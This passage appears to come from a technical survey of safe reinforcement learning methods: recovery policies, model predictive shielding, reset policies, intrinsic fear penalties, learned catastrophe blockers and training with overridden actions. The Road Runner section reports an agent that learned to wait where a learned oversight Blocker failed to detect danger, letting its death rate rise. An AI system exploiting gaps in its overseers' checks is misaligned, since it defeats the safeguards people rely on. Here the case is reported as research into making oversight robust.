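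Without recovery, there were 56 unsafe events per session on average. Switching to the recovery policy with an SQRL-style critic reduced this to 35. A new critic that also triggered the switch when it had too little data to support its estimate reduced it to 15. With that extra trigger turned off, the new critic still allowed 32, so nearly all its improvement over the SQRL-style critic came from switching in unfamiliar situations. The extra trigger had a similar effect with two different styles of recovery, cutting unsafe events from 32 to 16 with one and from 33 to 15 with the other, so the main weakness on this task was in detecting when to switch.

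The gains were smaller in simulation. The full method reduced unsafe events from 220 to 154 in a task with stacked blocks and from 358 to 310 in a task where the arm carried a nut to a peg. Shithil and Liu do not claim that their method guarantees zero violations.

### When rescues are unreliable

Even a fairly reliable recovery policy may be inadequate if the task policy needs it often. On Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, Daneshmand and colleagues found that 8.7% of recovery attempts ended in a fall. If an episode needs ten recoveries and each fails independently at that rate, the robot will finish without falling only about 40% of the time. On HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, the failure rate was more than 40 times lower, which would raise the chance of finishing without a fall to about 98%.

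Daneshmand and colleagues describe a cycle in which the agent keeps entering dangerous states, the recovery policy keeps failing, and the agent never learns to avoid those states. In their tests on Ant, a version of Recovery RL adapted to PPO fell about 52,000 times during training, compared with 38,000 for PPO without recovery. This result is weak evidence about the original method, which uses a different learning algorithm and a critic to decide when to switch. Their own method avoided the cycle by training the task policy to imitate recovery actions from successful rescues only, and it fell about 870 times.

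On a simulated two-legged walker, a sufficiently poor recovery policy led to about three times as many falls as having none, and ruined task learning. Daneshmand and colleagues therefore recommend measuring how often a recovery policy succeeds before using it to train a task policy. The starting states for that test matter. When they started from states that a trained task policy had reached, the recovery policy succeeded in 70 to 91% of attempts on Ant and 97 to 100% on the other two robots.

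## Keeping a trusted controller or a reset within reach

A recovery policy that fails even a few percent of the time is unsuitable where violations must almost never happen. A stricter rule lets the agent act freely only while it has a trusted way to return to safety, as in the Simplex architecture and the gas-turbine experiments of Hans and colleagues.

### Model predictive shielding

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (Bastani, 2019) uses simulation to check that the agent can recover from an action before taking it. At every step, the algorithm simulates the proposed action followed by up to N steps of a backup policy. If the simulated system reaches an invariant set, a set of states in which the backup policy can keep it indefinitely, without a safety violation on the way, the agent executes the proposed action. Otherwise, it executes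 the backup policy's action.

For the car 18 m from the wall at 10 m/s, the backup policy is full braking, and the invariant set contains the states in which the car has stopped short of the wall. If the task policy proposes coasting for half a second, the simulated car can still brake in time afterwards, so the real car coasts to 13 m from the wall. If the task policy then proposes coasting again, the simulated car hits the wall despite braking, so the real car brakes instead. Half a second later, it is 8.5 m from the wall at 8 m/s and needs 8 m to stop. The algorithm then checks the next proposal, so the task policy can regain control before the car stops.

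### Why the rule is safe when the model is right

Bastani proves safety by induction. A state is recoverable if the backup policy can bring the system from it into the invariant set within the simulated horizon without a violation.

1. The agent starts in the invariant set, so its first state is recoverable.
2. Suppose the current state is recoverable. If the simulation succeeds, the proposed action leads to another recoverable state, because that is what the simulation tested.
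3. If the simulation fails, the agent takes one step of the backup policy. This step either keeps it in the invariant set or leaves it fewer steps away, so the next state is again recoverable.

The agent therefore visits only recoverable states, none of which is a violation. The proof holds for any task policy. The invariant set allows a short simulation to guarantee safety for all later time. *Online Safety under Multiple Constraints and Input Bounds using gatekeeper* (2025) also proves this guarantee for a related filter. If the horizon is too short, the filter is overcautious but still safe. With a one-second horizon, it would reject any action that took the car above about 4 m/s, the highest speed from which the car can stop in that time.

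Bastani tested the method on a simulated cart that had to move right while keeping a pole within 0.15 radians of upright. An upright pole falls at the slightest disturbance, so he used a linear feedback controller to balance it and computed a region in which that controller keeps it up. A learned recovery policy steers the cart into this region. In runs of 200 steps, the length used in training, the task policy was perfectly safe without the shield and earned more reward than with it. In runs of 1,000 steps, almost none of the states the unshielded policy visited were safe, while the shielded version stayed safe throughout. Without the learned recovery policy, the shielded cart hardly moved, because it could never leave the small region around balance. Bastani computed that region using a polynomial approximation of the cart's dynamics, so, as he acknowledges, the proof does not strictly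 cover this test.

### Wrong models and noise

The induction fails if the real system behaves differently from the simulation. Suppose the road is wet and the brakes slow the car at only 3 m/s², but the model still uses 4. The filter lets the car coast until it is 13 m from the wall, and even with full braking from there, the car hits the wall at about 4.7 m/s.

Borquez and Fisac (2026), in *Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies*, measured this effect on simulated racing cars. Their filter's backup was to brake with the steering straight, fully left or fully right. A permissive setting allowed each step to use up to 55% of the remaining clearance, and a cautious one allowed 8%. When the filter had the correct friction value, neither setting led to a crash in 60 laps. When they lowered the friction without updating the filter's value, the car crashed in 10 of 60 laps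 with the permissive setting and in none with the cautious one. Without the filter, the policy crashed in 45 of 60 laps on the normal surface and in all 60 on the slippery one. Extra margin can compensate for some model error, though here it added about one second per 30-second lap on the normal surface.

Another filter became more cautious whenever the policy's camera-like laser scans looked unfamiliar. It completed all 60 slippery laps, half a second faster than the cautious filter. The scans contained no information about friction, but the method worked because the unfamiliar places were sharp corners, where low friction mattered most.

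When disturbances are random, a single successful simulation no longer shows that the backup will work. In *Robust Model Predictive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Dynamics*, Li and Bastani (2019) simulate the backup many times and fit a box around the states reached at each step. The filter accepts an action only if the planned path stays at least a box's width inside the safe region and ends well inside the invariant set. This makes recovery highly probable, with a small additional chance that the sampled runs were misleading.

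The risks of individual steps also add up, so each step may use only a small part of the permitted risk, as in RECREG. With a limit of 1% over 1,000 steps, an even split allows 0.001% per step. For every decision, plain sampling would require about 300,000 simulated runs without a failure to confirm a risk that small at 95% confidence. Goodall and Belardinelli (2026) avoid sampling in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models*. They learn the dynamics with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives a range of uncertainty with each prediction, and compute directly whether the backup's likely path is safe. Their method does not need a known model, but the designer must still provide a linear backup controller with a verified invariant set, and the safety guarantee holds only once the learned model is well calibrated.

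### Choosing when to switch

Even with a perfect model, model predictive shielding can prevent an agent from doing something safe. Suppose a car must cross a railway line without stopping on it, and its backup policy is to brake fully. At some point on the approach, braking after the next step would leave the car on the tracks, so the shield rejects that step and brakes immediately, and the car never crosses.

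*Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compares three filters that handle this problem differently. Model predictive shielding tests a switch to the backup after one step. The gatekeeper method tests many switching times and uses the latest one that works, so it would find that the car can drive on for two seconds and then stop beyond the tracks. A backup control barrier function makes the smallest correction that keeps the system in states from which the backup works.

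The tests paired the filters with hand-designed task controllers. In a hallway, a robot had to reach a goal while an obstacle as wide as the hallway repeatedly swept through. The robot's backup was to hide in a side pocket. On a simulated highway, the car's lane was clear, and its backup was to change lanes. The percentages are the share of time the filter left the task controller's action unchanged, averaged over five trials.

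| Filter | Hallway | Reached the goal in the hallway | Highway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backup control barrier function | 28.8% | No | 60.8% |
| Model predictive shielding | 55.3% | No | 67.5% |
| Gatekeeper | 87.5% | Yes | 100% |

Testing more switching times took about 11 ms per decision in the hallway, against 1.3 ms for model predictive shielding, but running the simulations in parallel removed the difference. The more serious drawback is greater dependence on the model. While the car is on the tracks, braking can no longer return it to safety, so it relies on the task controller and the surroundings behaving as predicted until the switch. This is a stronger assumption when the task policy is still learning and adds random exploration to its actions.

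### Leave No Trace

In *Leave no Trace* (Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues, 2017), the agent learns to undo its attempts while it learns the task, without assuming a model or a verified controller. After each attempt by the task policy, a reset policy tries to return the system to its starting conditions and earns reward for getting close to them. The reset policy's value function estimates how well a reset would go after a proposed action. If the estimate is below a threshold, the algorithm triggers an early abort, cancelling the action and handing control to the reset policy. If the reset policy fails a set number of times in a row, the algorithm calls for a manual reset. As the reset policy improves, the task policy can go further before an abort.

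An ensemble of value functions, usually 20, makes the estimate. The designer can have the agent abort when any of the values is below the threshold, when their average is, or only when all of them are. With a threshold of 10 and estimates of 5, 12 and 20, only the first rule would trigger an abort. On a small grid, the agent explored efficiently only under the last rule, which is the least cautious. On the continuous tasks, the choice of rule made little difference, but an agent with a single network instead of the ensemble failed to learn to push a puck.

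The five continuous tasks were simulated. An arm pushed a puck that could leave its workspace, and two running robots could fall off a cliff. The other two tasks, catching a ball in a cup and inserting a peg, were fully reversible. On the pushing task, the method learned somewhat more slowly than an agent that was reset after every episode, but it eventually matched that agent's reward with half as many manual resets. For one of the runners, it needed about a tenth as many manual resets and earned considerably more reward, because it wasted less time at the bottom of the cliff.

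Allowing more reset attempts further reduces manual resets, but the agent spends longer in states it cannot leave. With one attempt on the pushing task, the method used 64% fewer manual resets than resetting after every episode. Allowing four attempts cut the remaining manual resets by a factor of 2.5 and lowered the reward by less than a quarter.

The abort threshold is harder to interpret than these results suggest. If the reset reward is 1 for a successful return and 0 otherwise, the value is close to the probability of a successful reset. In most of the continuous tasks, however, the reward depended on quantities such as distance from the start, and the values ranged from 0 to 100. With the discount factor of 0.99, an agent stuck forever in a state with a reset reward of 0.1 would have a value of 10, which equals the default threshold. Yet the algorithm counted a reset as successful only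 if the reward was above 0.7.

Eysenbach and colleagues acknowledge that the agent cannot learn to avoid a dangerous state until it has visited that state or a similar one. The method also treats a broken glass and a misplaced block as equally bad. A real robot would need sensors to detect whether a reset succeeded.

### When no way back exists

Shaik and Venkataraman (2026), in *REVERSAL-BENCH*, tested Leave No Trace and other methods in simulated tasks where they could adjust how easily the agent became permanently trapped. The agents could not call for a manual reset. In one navigation task, a force pulled the agent into a trap. Nearly all Leave No Trace runs ended in the trap at the most severe setting, but none did when the force was weak enough to escape, so the obstacle itself was not the cause. Because nobody frees a trapped agent, even a small risk of getting trapped at each step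 is enough to produce this result over a long run.

A learned critic was then added to estimate the chance of returning to the start and take over when that chance is low. It reduced the share of trapped runs from 63% to zero at a mild setting and from 85% to 21% at a middle setting, but made almost no difference at harder settings. A shield that used the simulator to identify recoverable states prevented every entrapment at all settings, so the learned critic's failures were avoidable. But at the two hardest settings, the agent never reached the goal even with this ideal shield.

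In another task, a robot arm pushed a cube near the edge of a table. The critic predicted falls accurately, but at a severe setting the cube ended up on the floor in about 95% of runs, whether the arm had no shield, the learned shield or the ideal one. The cube started close to the edge and was already sliding outward. The arm could not reach around to stop it, so a shield could only raise an alarm.

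### Learned and verified ways back

A learned recovery policy can handle manoeuvres for which nobody can write a controller, and it may work from many more states than a verified controller, but there is no proof that it will work. Model predictive shielding restores much of that assurance by simulating the learned policy before relying on it and requiring the simulation to end in a verified set of states. If the model is accurate, a bad recovery policy causes unnecessary interventions but no violations. Leave No Trace and Recovery RL have no such check, so an error in a learned value can let the agent enter a state from which it cannot recover.

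A designer without a learned recovery policy can also start from a small verified set and enlarge it. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how to add every state from which the backup policy safely reaches the set within a fixed time. For the car, the original set might contain only states where it is stationary, and allowing 2.5 s of braking adds speeds up to 10 m/s wherever there is room to stop. *Generalizations of Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) points out that the enlarged set depends on the backup policy. If the backup braked at only half strength, the same 2.5 s would add speeds only up to 5 m/s. *SAFTER* (2026) cites a 2025 method by Rabiee and Safari that trains a neural network as the backup to make the set larger.

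In RECREG, Goodall and Belardinelli train the backup policy and the task policy at the same time, so the backup will generally be less safe early in training than their guarantee requires.

### Reset, retreat or stop

A full reset returns the system to where an episode begins. It suits training, because the next attempt can start immediately. The designer must supply a measure of success for the reset, a threshold for aborting and usually a person to handle failed resets. Some later work avoids learning a reset policy. According to *Find Something You Can't Do* (2026), Gupta and colleagues chose tasks so that one could start where another ended. In *ENPIRE* (2026), coding agents write the reset routine from existing tools for vision, grasping and motion planning. One routine pulls a graphics card out of a motherboard so that the robot can practise inserting it again.

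Requiring a full reset is wrong for tasks that are meant to be irreversible. A robot that glues two parts together cannot undo a good joint, so an accurate reset critic would block the final step. Eysenbach and colleagues exclude such tasks by assuming the agent can return from at least one of the states with the highest reward. On one of their grids, which had two equally good goals, the reset policy kept the agent out of the goal it could not leave.

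A retreat to a nearby safe state preserves more of the agent's progress. The designer must supply a set of states where a controller can keep the agent, a policy for reaching them and a way to check that the policy will succeed. Bastani's examples of such states include a walking robot standing upright and a quadcopter hovering. But a quadcopter with a nearly empty battery should not retreat to a hover, because it will soon fall. A model that leaves out the battery level would still classify the hover as safe forever. Retreats can also stall the task, as in the hallway, where two of the filters kept sending the robot back to the side pocket.

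A safe stop needs the least preparation. For a slow robot on a factory floor, a reliable brake and a conservative estimate of the stopping distance may be enough. Stopping is the wrong choice for a car in the fast lane of a motorway, because the vehicle behind may be unable to stop in time. The car needs a backup that takes it to the hard shoulder and a model that includes the surrounding traffic. Cutting the power is also a poor way to stop a machine that needs power to stay up. A drone that switches off its motors at 20 m hits the ground at about 20 m/s, so its backup has to be a controlled landing.

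## Penalizing predicted catastrophes in the learning target

A designer who has no trusted controller and cannot reset the system can still change what the agent learns. One method, intrinsic fear, lowers the Q-learning target near predicted catastrophes. Lipton and colleagues released it in 2016 and revised it in 2018. They designed it for deep Q-networks (DQNs), the neural networks that estimate Q, because DQN agents kept returning to catastrophes they had already learned to avoid.

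### How a network forgets its crashes

A value table keeps its entry for a crash until the agent returns to that state, but a neural network uses the same weights for all states, so training on familiar states also changes its estimates for states the agent no longer visits. Once the agent learns to avoid crashes, it collects no new crash data to correct these changes. The estimates can drift until a fatal action has the highest value, and the agent crashes again. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting, where "catastrophic" describes how much the network forgets, not the accidents.

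Storing more old data only delays the problem. Suppose 1,000 of the million steps in a replay buffer come from crashes. A random batch of 32 steps includes at least one crash step about 3% of the time. If the agent avoids crashes for a billion more steps and stores them all, only about one batch in 31,000 will include a crash step.

In *Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nolle, Dusparic and colleagues (2026) observed the effect of a limited buffer in simulated parking. They trained agents on four types of parking space in turn, for 500,000 steps each. A soft actor-critic agent with a buffer of a million steps still performed well on the first type after switching to the second. Its success rate on the first type began to fall only at around 1.25 million steps, when new data had overwritten half of the steps from that task. PPO, which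 discards its data after each round of updates, forgot the first task soon after the switch. The networks could learn all four skills, since agents that practised them in random order did about as well as agents trained on a single type. The study tested parking skills rather than memories of accidents, but a full buffer discards old data on both in the same way.

### Adventure Seeker

Lipton and colleagues demonstrated the problem with a simple game. A player stands at a position between 0 and 1 on a hill that slopes up to the right. Each move shifts the player left or right by 0.01, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. The reward at each step equals the position, so it increases toward the top. A player who passes either end falls off, and the episode ends. The best policy is to move right below a single threshold position and left above it.

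A DQN quickly learns a good policy for this game, but with further training it collapses to a policy that moves right from every position, and the player walks off the edge. Lipton and colleagues attribute the collapse to the shape of the reward, which rises all the way to the edge. If the network's training data include no recent falls, they show only that higher positions earn more reward.

### The fear model and the modified target

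Intrinsic fear adds a second network, the fear model F, which takes a state and outputs a danger score between 0 and 1. Training works as follows:

1. When a catastrophe occurs, the algorithm copies the states from the last few steps before it into a danger buffer. The number of steps is called the fear radius.
2. States that the agent passed through without a catastrophe inside that radius go into a safe buffer.
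3. After every step, the fear model trains on a batch drawn half from the danger buffer, with the label 1, and half from the safe buffer, with the label 0.
4. The Q-network trains on its usual random batches, but with fear subtracted from the target.

The new target is

r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − λ · F(s′)

where the fear factor λ sets the size of the penalty. If s′ is itself a catastrophe that ends the episode, the target is r − λ. Lipton and colleagues found that large fear factors trained more stably when they increased λ gradually from zero. In Adventure Seeker, λ reached its full value of 40 after 1,000 steps, so a linear increase would make it 10 at step 250.

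The published target omits the discount factor γ, although the paper's ordinary Q-learning target includes it. This is probably a mistake, because a player who never fell would collect rewards forever, and without a discount the value estimates would grow without limit.

Suppose the player at 0.97 moves right to 0.98, where the best available value is 50 and F is 0.6. With γ = 0.99 and λ = 40, the target is 0.97 + 49.5 − 24 = 26.47. If the player moves left to 0.96, where the best value is also 50 but F is 0.2, the target is 0.97 + 49.5 − 8 = 42.47. Without the fear penalty, both targets would be 50.47. Training therefore favours moving left, even though the player falls in neither case.

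The Q-network can still forget that falling is bad, but a policy that drifts toward the edge enters the danger zone first, where the fear model penalizes it. Catastrophes are rare enough for the danger buffer to keep them all, and half of every batch comes from that buffer, so the fear model doesn't forget them.

Because of this balanced sampling, F is also not the true probability of a catastrophe. Suppose a state accounts for 10 of the 1,000 entries in the danger buffer and 100 of the 100,000 in the safe buffer. Catastrophe followed 10 of the 110 visits, or about 9%. But the state is ten times as common among the danger examples as among the safe ones, so a well-trained fear model outputs about 0.91. A designer therefore cannot set λ to the estimated harm of a catastrophe and treat F as its probability.

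### What the theorems guarantee

Subtracting fear changes the agent's objective, so the agent might learn a worse policy for the original task. Lipton and colleagues prove a limit on how much worse. They assume that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that an optimal policy for the original task visits danger states with probability at most ε. If the fear model is accurate, the best policy for the penalized task earns an average reward on the original task within λε of the optimum.

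The original optimal policy incurs at most λε in penalties on average, so its penalized score is at most λε below its reward. The best policy for the penalized task has at least as high a penalized score, and its reward before penalties is at least as high as that score, so its reward is at most λε below the original optimum.

With λ = 0.5 and ε = 0.01, the loss is at most 0.005. With λ = 40, the limit exceeds 1 once ε passes 0.025, so the theorem gives no information, because average rewards lie between 0 and 1. Adventure Seeker is probably such a case, since reward increases toward the edge and the best policy stays near it. With a discount factor of 0.99, a rough calculation puts the best threshold near 0.95, about five moves from the top edge. A fear radius of five steps would start the danger zone at about the same place, and the optimal player would spend far more than 2.5% of the time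 there. The real loss may still be small, since a player who hovers around 0.90 earns only about 0.05 less per step.

A second theorem covers errors in the fear model. If the agent uses its normal discount factor, the average loss is at most a constant times

λ · (V + log(1/δ)) / N

Here N is the number of training examples, δ is the probability that the bound fails, and V is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the classifier is. A lower discount factor makes the agent less sensitive to errors in the fear model but adds a loss because the agent plans less far ahead. With the proof's constant of 3,200, λ = 40, V = 100 and δ = 0.05, the bound falls to 1, the full range of the task reward, only after about 13 million examples.

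This theorem also assumes that the fear model's training examples have the same distribution as the states on which its errors matter. In practice, updating the fear model changes the policy, which then visits different states. The paper's appendix adds a term for this, proportional to λ and to the difference between the states that successive policies visit. The term shrinks only as the policy stabilizes, so collecting more examples from the old policy does not reduce it.

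Both theorems bound how much reward the agent loses but not the number of catastrophes, so the case for intrinsic fear as a safety method depends on the experiments.

### Results in toy problems and Atari games

In Adventure Seeker, with a fear radius of 5, every agent with intrinsic fear stopped falling within 14 runs of the game, while ordinary DQN agents kept dying.

Cart-Pole, in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, needed a larger radius. With a short one, some agents survived for millions of steps while others had many catastrophes. In the bad runs, the fear model gave high scores for exactly the last five moves before a catastrophe, when the agent could no longer recover. In the better runs, it often gave scores between 0.1 and 0.5. Lipton and colleagues suspect that the agent learned more from these graded scores than from a sudden jump, and they set the radius to 20.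 The ordinary DQN settled at a constant rate of catastrophes.

A simpler attempt to prevent forgetting, sampling catastrophic states more often when updating the DQN, did no better than the ordinary DQN. *Learning Robust and Adaptive Real-World Continuous Control Using Simulation and Transfer Learning* (2018) describes a related attempt with an agent that still crashed periodically after hundreds of millions of steps. When an episode ended in a negative reward, the algorithm saved that episode's starting state and sometimes began a later episode from it. The agent became more cautious, but its average reward did not improve.

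In three Atari games, Lipton and colleagues counted each lost life as a catastrophe and used a fear radius of 5 and a fear factor of 0.5. In Asteroids, the agent with intrinsic fear earned more reward and had fewer catastrophes than the DQN. In Freeway, where a chicken must cross a busy road, the DQN never scored in the time allowed, while the agent with intrinsic fear improved rapidly. This result shows that the penalty can guide exploration, but it is not evidence about forgetting, because the DQN had not yet learned a successful policy to forget.

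In Seaquest, reward rose but the rate of catastrophes stayed about the same. Lipton and colleagues suggest that the agent may have found policies that trade lives for points.

### Blocking catastrophes in Atari games

*Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) instead used a learned predictor to block actions. A person watched an agent play a slowed-down Atari game for about four and a half hours and stopped each catastrophic action before it took effect. A neural network called the Blocker then learned to imitate the person's decisions and took over for the rest of training. The agent received a penalty for each blocked action, but its safety did not depend on learning from the penalty.

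The researchers defined one catastrophe per game: moving the paddle near the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting one's own barriers in Space Invaders, and dying on the first level of Road Runner. Agents without oversight caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. Agents with the Blocker caused none in Pong or Space Invaders. In Road Runner, the death rate fell from one per 200 frames to one per 10,000.

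An earlier version of the Road Runner Blocker failed more seriously. In Road Runner, an agent can score more by dying at the right moment and repeating the first level than by going on to the second. After 16 million frames, the agent found that if it waited in the top right corner of the screen, the Blocker did not detect the danger, and the death rate rose almost to that of an agent without oversight. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting labels in the training data and retrained the Blocker, which cut the average death rate by a factor of 20. The original labels were part of the problem, but the reward also favoured any behaviour that got past the Blocker.

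Saunders and colleagues also trained agents with penalties alone after the period of human oversight. In Pong and Road Runner, they made the penalty larger than the highest return an agent could earn in an episode. Catastrophes became much rarer but continued in all three games.

They then tested in Pong whether forgetting was the cause. The table shows how often a trained agent still attempted catastrophic actions while the Blocker was there to stop them.

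| Agent | Attempts per episode while still learning | Attempts per episode with learning switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses actions at random according to its policy | 0.012 | 0.003 |
| Always chooses its most probable action | 0.079 | 0 |

Removing the randomness did not help while the agent was still learning, but stopping the learning helped. After the agent had mastered the game, the probability it assigned to a catastrophic action still varied between one in a billion and three in ten. This strongly suggests that continued training was undoing what the agent had learned, as Lipton and colleagues had described.

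Human oversight was feasible because the agent attempted catastrophes often at first. In Pong, the person spent 0.8 seconds on each observation, one observation in 166 was catastrophic, and the Blocker needed 120 catastrophic examples. At those rates, collecting the examples would take about 4.4 hours. Once the agent had learned to avoid catastrophes, only about one observation in 100,000 was catastrophic, and collecting 120 examples would have taken about 110 days. *UniIntervene++* (2026) reduces the human workload in physical robot learning with an intervention agent that learns alongside the policy, but keeps a person ready to take over.

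### What an override can do and a penalty cannot

An override can stop a catastrophic action the first time the agent proposes it, and it keeps working after the policy has forgotten the danger. One override can also protect several agents. The Pong Blocker prevented every catastrophe for agents with other designs, including one that Saunders and colleagues had trained to seek catastrophes. A penalty affects behaviour only through later updates, so it cannot stop an action, including one that the agent picks at random to explore. Dalal and colleagues found that agents penalized near a boundary still committed many violations.

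A penalty can help with catastrophes that no last-moment correction would prevent. Saunders and colleagues give the example of losing a point in Pong, where the decisive mistake may come hundreds of frames before the miss. Bootstrapping can propagate the penalty back to that mistake, so the agent can learn to position the paddle better. For their experiments, they chose catastrophes that a person could avert at the last moment, so their results do not show that a Blocker could handle those that must be prevented earlier. A penalty also doesn't require the designer to supply a safe replacement action, and it adds no computation after training.

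### Later fear signals

Lipton and colleagues' agents had to experience catastrophes before they could learn to fear them. In *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning*, Sanchez, Sahin and colleagues (2025) instead trained a fear model on prepared examples, using 38 short sequences in which the agent approached danger and 38 harmless ones. Each sequence covered three actions, so the model could learn to recognize movement toward danger as well as the sight of it. The agent received a penalty when the similarity between its recent behaviour and the dangerous examples passed a threshold.

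One test of the fear signal used a simulated street scene where the agent had to reach a goal along the pavement. Stepping into the road ended the episode without any negative reward. Episodes could last up to 150 steps, and an agent without fear averaged 115. Agents with fear averaged 129 steps at a threshold of 0.25, 135 at 0.60 and 108 at 0.95, so the strictest definition of danger gave no benefit. None of these agents learned the task. Their average reward was at most 0.001, compared with 0.769 for an earlier method that used a known optimal policy. Survival alone is weak evidence that a fear signal is useful, because an agent can also survive by staying away from the road and never looking for the goal.

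An older fear model that took single images as input reduced the average episode to 61 steps. It penalized the agent by about half a point per step throughout the episode, so the agent lost less by going into the road and ending the episode early. Too many false alarms in a fear signal can therefore encourage catastrophes.

*Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (Gao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) identifies another reason agents enter dangerous states. When an agent picks the action with the lowest estimated cost, it tends to pick one whose cost the critic has underestimated. Suppose two actions both have a true cost of 10, and each estimate is independently equally likely to be 8 or 12. The lower of the two estimates is 8 in three cases out of four, so it averages 9.

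To counter this bias, Gao and colleagues store recent unsafe states and add an extra cost to states that resemble them. In their tests, this reduced both the underestimation and the constraint violations. Replacing the extra cost with a constant of 3, 5 or 15 made the policy worse, and the constant of 5 led to more violations than 3, so where the penalty applies matters as well as its size. They store only unsafe states that the previous version of the policy visited, which keeps the examples relevant to current behaviour but, unlike the danger buffer of Lipton and colleagues, discards old catastrophes. In running tasks with a speed limit, the agents met the constraint throughout training, but the constraint allowed a total cost of 25, so they could still exceed the limit on some steps.

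A single fear signal can also serve as both a penalty and an override trigger. In *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026) compute fear as a weighted sum of the predicted probability of a safety violation and the uncertainty of a learned world model. The algorithm subtracts a multiple of this fear inside the discounted part of the learning target and raises the multiplier when average fear exceeds a chosen level. If fear passes a threshold, an expert controller takes over. The threshold is lower when the world model has recently predicted poorly, so the expert takes over sooner in unfamiliar situations.

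Hu and colleagues also calculate how large the penalty for an actual violation must be to make every trajectory that ends in one worth less than every safe trajectory. With rewards between 0 and 1, a discount factor of 0.99 and a crash ten steps away, an agent can collect at most about 9.6 before crashing. The penalty must exceed about 10.6 because it is discounted too, and the fear terms raise the requirement further. This calculation assumes that the agent knows for certain whether it will crash. An agent may still accept a small chance of a crash for enough extra reward, so even a penalty this large does not replace the expert's intervention.

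In 100 test scenarios where simulated traffic behaved dangerously, their agent collided in 13.2% of cases, compared with 29.0% for an earlier fear-based method and 43.8% for soft actor-critic. In ordinary traffic, the rates were 8.8%, 12.4% and 21.2%. The expert's interventions also gave the agent manoeuvres to imitate, so it is unclear from these figures how much of the improvement came from the fear penalty.

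## Training a policy whose actions are overridden

Safety layers, recovery policies and backup policies can all replace the action the task policy proposes with a different one. Suppose the car is 18 m from the wall at 10 m/s, the task policy proposes accelerating, and a filter brakes fully instead. Half a second later the car is 13.5 m from the wall at 8 m/s. The reward for that step came from braking, so the designer has to decide whether the training algorithm should associate that reward with the proposed action or the executed one.

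How to train a policy whose actions are overridden depends on the algorithm. An off-policy algorithm, such as Q-learning or soft actor-critic, can learn from actions that any policy chose, so it can reuse old steps from a replay buffer. An on-policy algorithm, such as PPO, learns only from actions that its current policy has just sampled.

### Recording the proposed action, the executed action or both

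If the algorithm stores the proposed action, the record pairs accelerating with a slower car. This correctly describes the car with its filter, which is the system the task policy controls, though not the car alone. The policy therefore learns what its proposals lead to. However, nothing discourages it from proposing dangerous actions, because accelerating and braking appear to have the same result. The records also go out of date when the filter changes, for example if a safety critic that is still learning later lets the acceleration through.

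If the algorithm stores the executed action, the record is correct whatever the filter does. But the buffer contains no example of what happens when the policy proposes accelerating in that state. The value estimate for accelerating is extrapolated from other states and actions, and if it is too high, no data will correct it and the policy will keep proposing the action. The error can also spread through bootstrapping, because the target for the previous state may use the value of the proposed action.

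An off-policy algorithm can store two records of an overridden step, one with the action the policy proposed and one with the full braking the filter applied. Both describe the filtered car correctly, because if the policy had proposed full braking, the filter would have let it through with the same result. However, overridden steps then count twice in training unless the designer reduces their weight.

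The designer can also store the proposed action and subtract a penalty from the reward for each override, so that dangerous proposals no longer look as good as safe ones. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a survey and benchmark by Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, compares variants named "naive", "safe action", "both" and "adaption penalty" for filters that project or replace actions. It also includes masking, which restricts the policy to safe actions before it chooses. The designer then doesn't have to decide which action to store, because the proposed and executed actions are always the same.

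### Relabelling in Recovery RL

Recovery RL trains its task policy on the actions that policy proposes, but trains its safety critic and recovery policy on the actions actually executed. Thananjeyan and colleagues use the term relabelling for replacing executed actions with proposed ones in the task policy's records. When they removed relabelling in the plain block task, the agent rarely succeeded. They attribute this to the task policy being unable to connect its proposals with the results, so that it might keep proposing the same unsafe actions. They tested this on only one simulated task with one learning algorithm, soft actor-critic, but the effect was large.

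The safety critic needs to be trained on the executed action. If it were trained on the proposed action, it would learn that accelerating at 18 m is safe, because the filter braked every time the policy proposed it. The critic would then stop rejecting the acceleration, and the car would crash.

### Why on-policy algorithms need the proposed action

A policy-gradient algorithm makes an action more likely if its result was better than expected and less likely if it was worse. The size of the adjustment depends on how the action's probability changes with the policy's parameters, so the calculation is valid only for actions the policy sampled.

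Suppose the policy draws an acceleration from a normal distribution with mean 2 m/s² and standard deviation 0.5 m/s². It proposes 2, but the filter executes −4. The gradient of the log-probability with respect to the mean is the action minus the mean, divided by the variance. For an action one standard deviation from the mean, this is 2 or −2. For the executed action, it is −6/0.25 = −24. Braking probably earned less reward than expected, so after this single override the algorithm would make braking less likely by raising the mean acceleration, with a step 12 times as large as usual.

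The remedy is to compute the policy gradient from the probability of the proposed action and the result of the executed one. Gros, Zanon and Bemporad (2020) proved in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Projection on a Safe Set* that this gradient is unbiased for a randomized policy whose actions are projected. The probability of the executed action is generally impractical to compute because the projection moves many different proposals onto the edge of the safe set.

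### The override as part of the environment or the policy

*Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two ways to set up the learning problem. In safe environment reinforcement learning, the filter is part of the environment. The task policy proposes an action, the environment corrects it internally, and the learning algorithm needs no changes. In safe policy reinforcement learning, the correction is the last layer of the policy. The value function then scores executed actions, and training backpropagates gradients through the correction.

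Storing the executed action is appropriate when the safety layer is treated as part of the policy, provided that the algorithm also corrects the next action before computing the critic's target. Recovery RL's task policy would fail if trained on the same records, because it learns as if its proposed actions were executed.

Markgraf and colleagues prove that the best achievable return is the same in both views. Any policy combined with the filter behaves like some safe policy, and any safe policy can propose its actions without triggering the filter. But in practice the two views can lead to different results, because the algorithms follow different gradients and may settle on different policies.

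### Many proposals with one result

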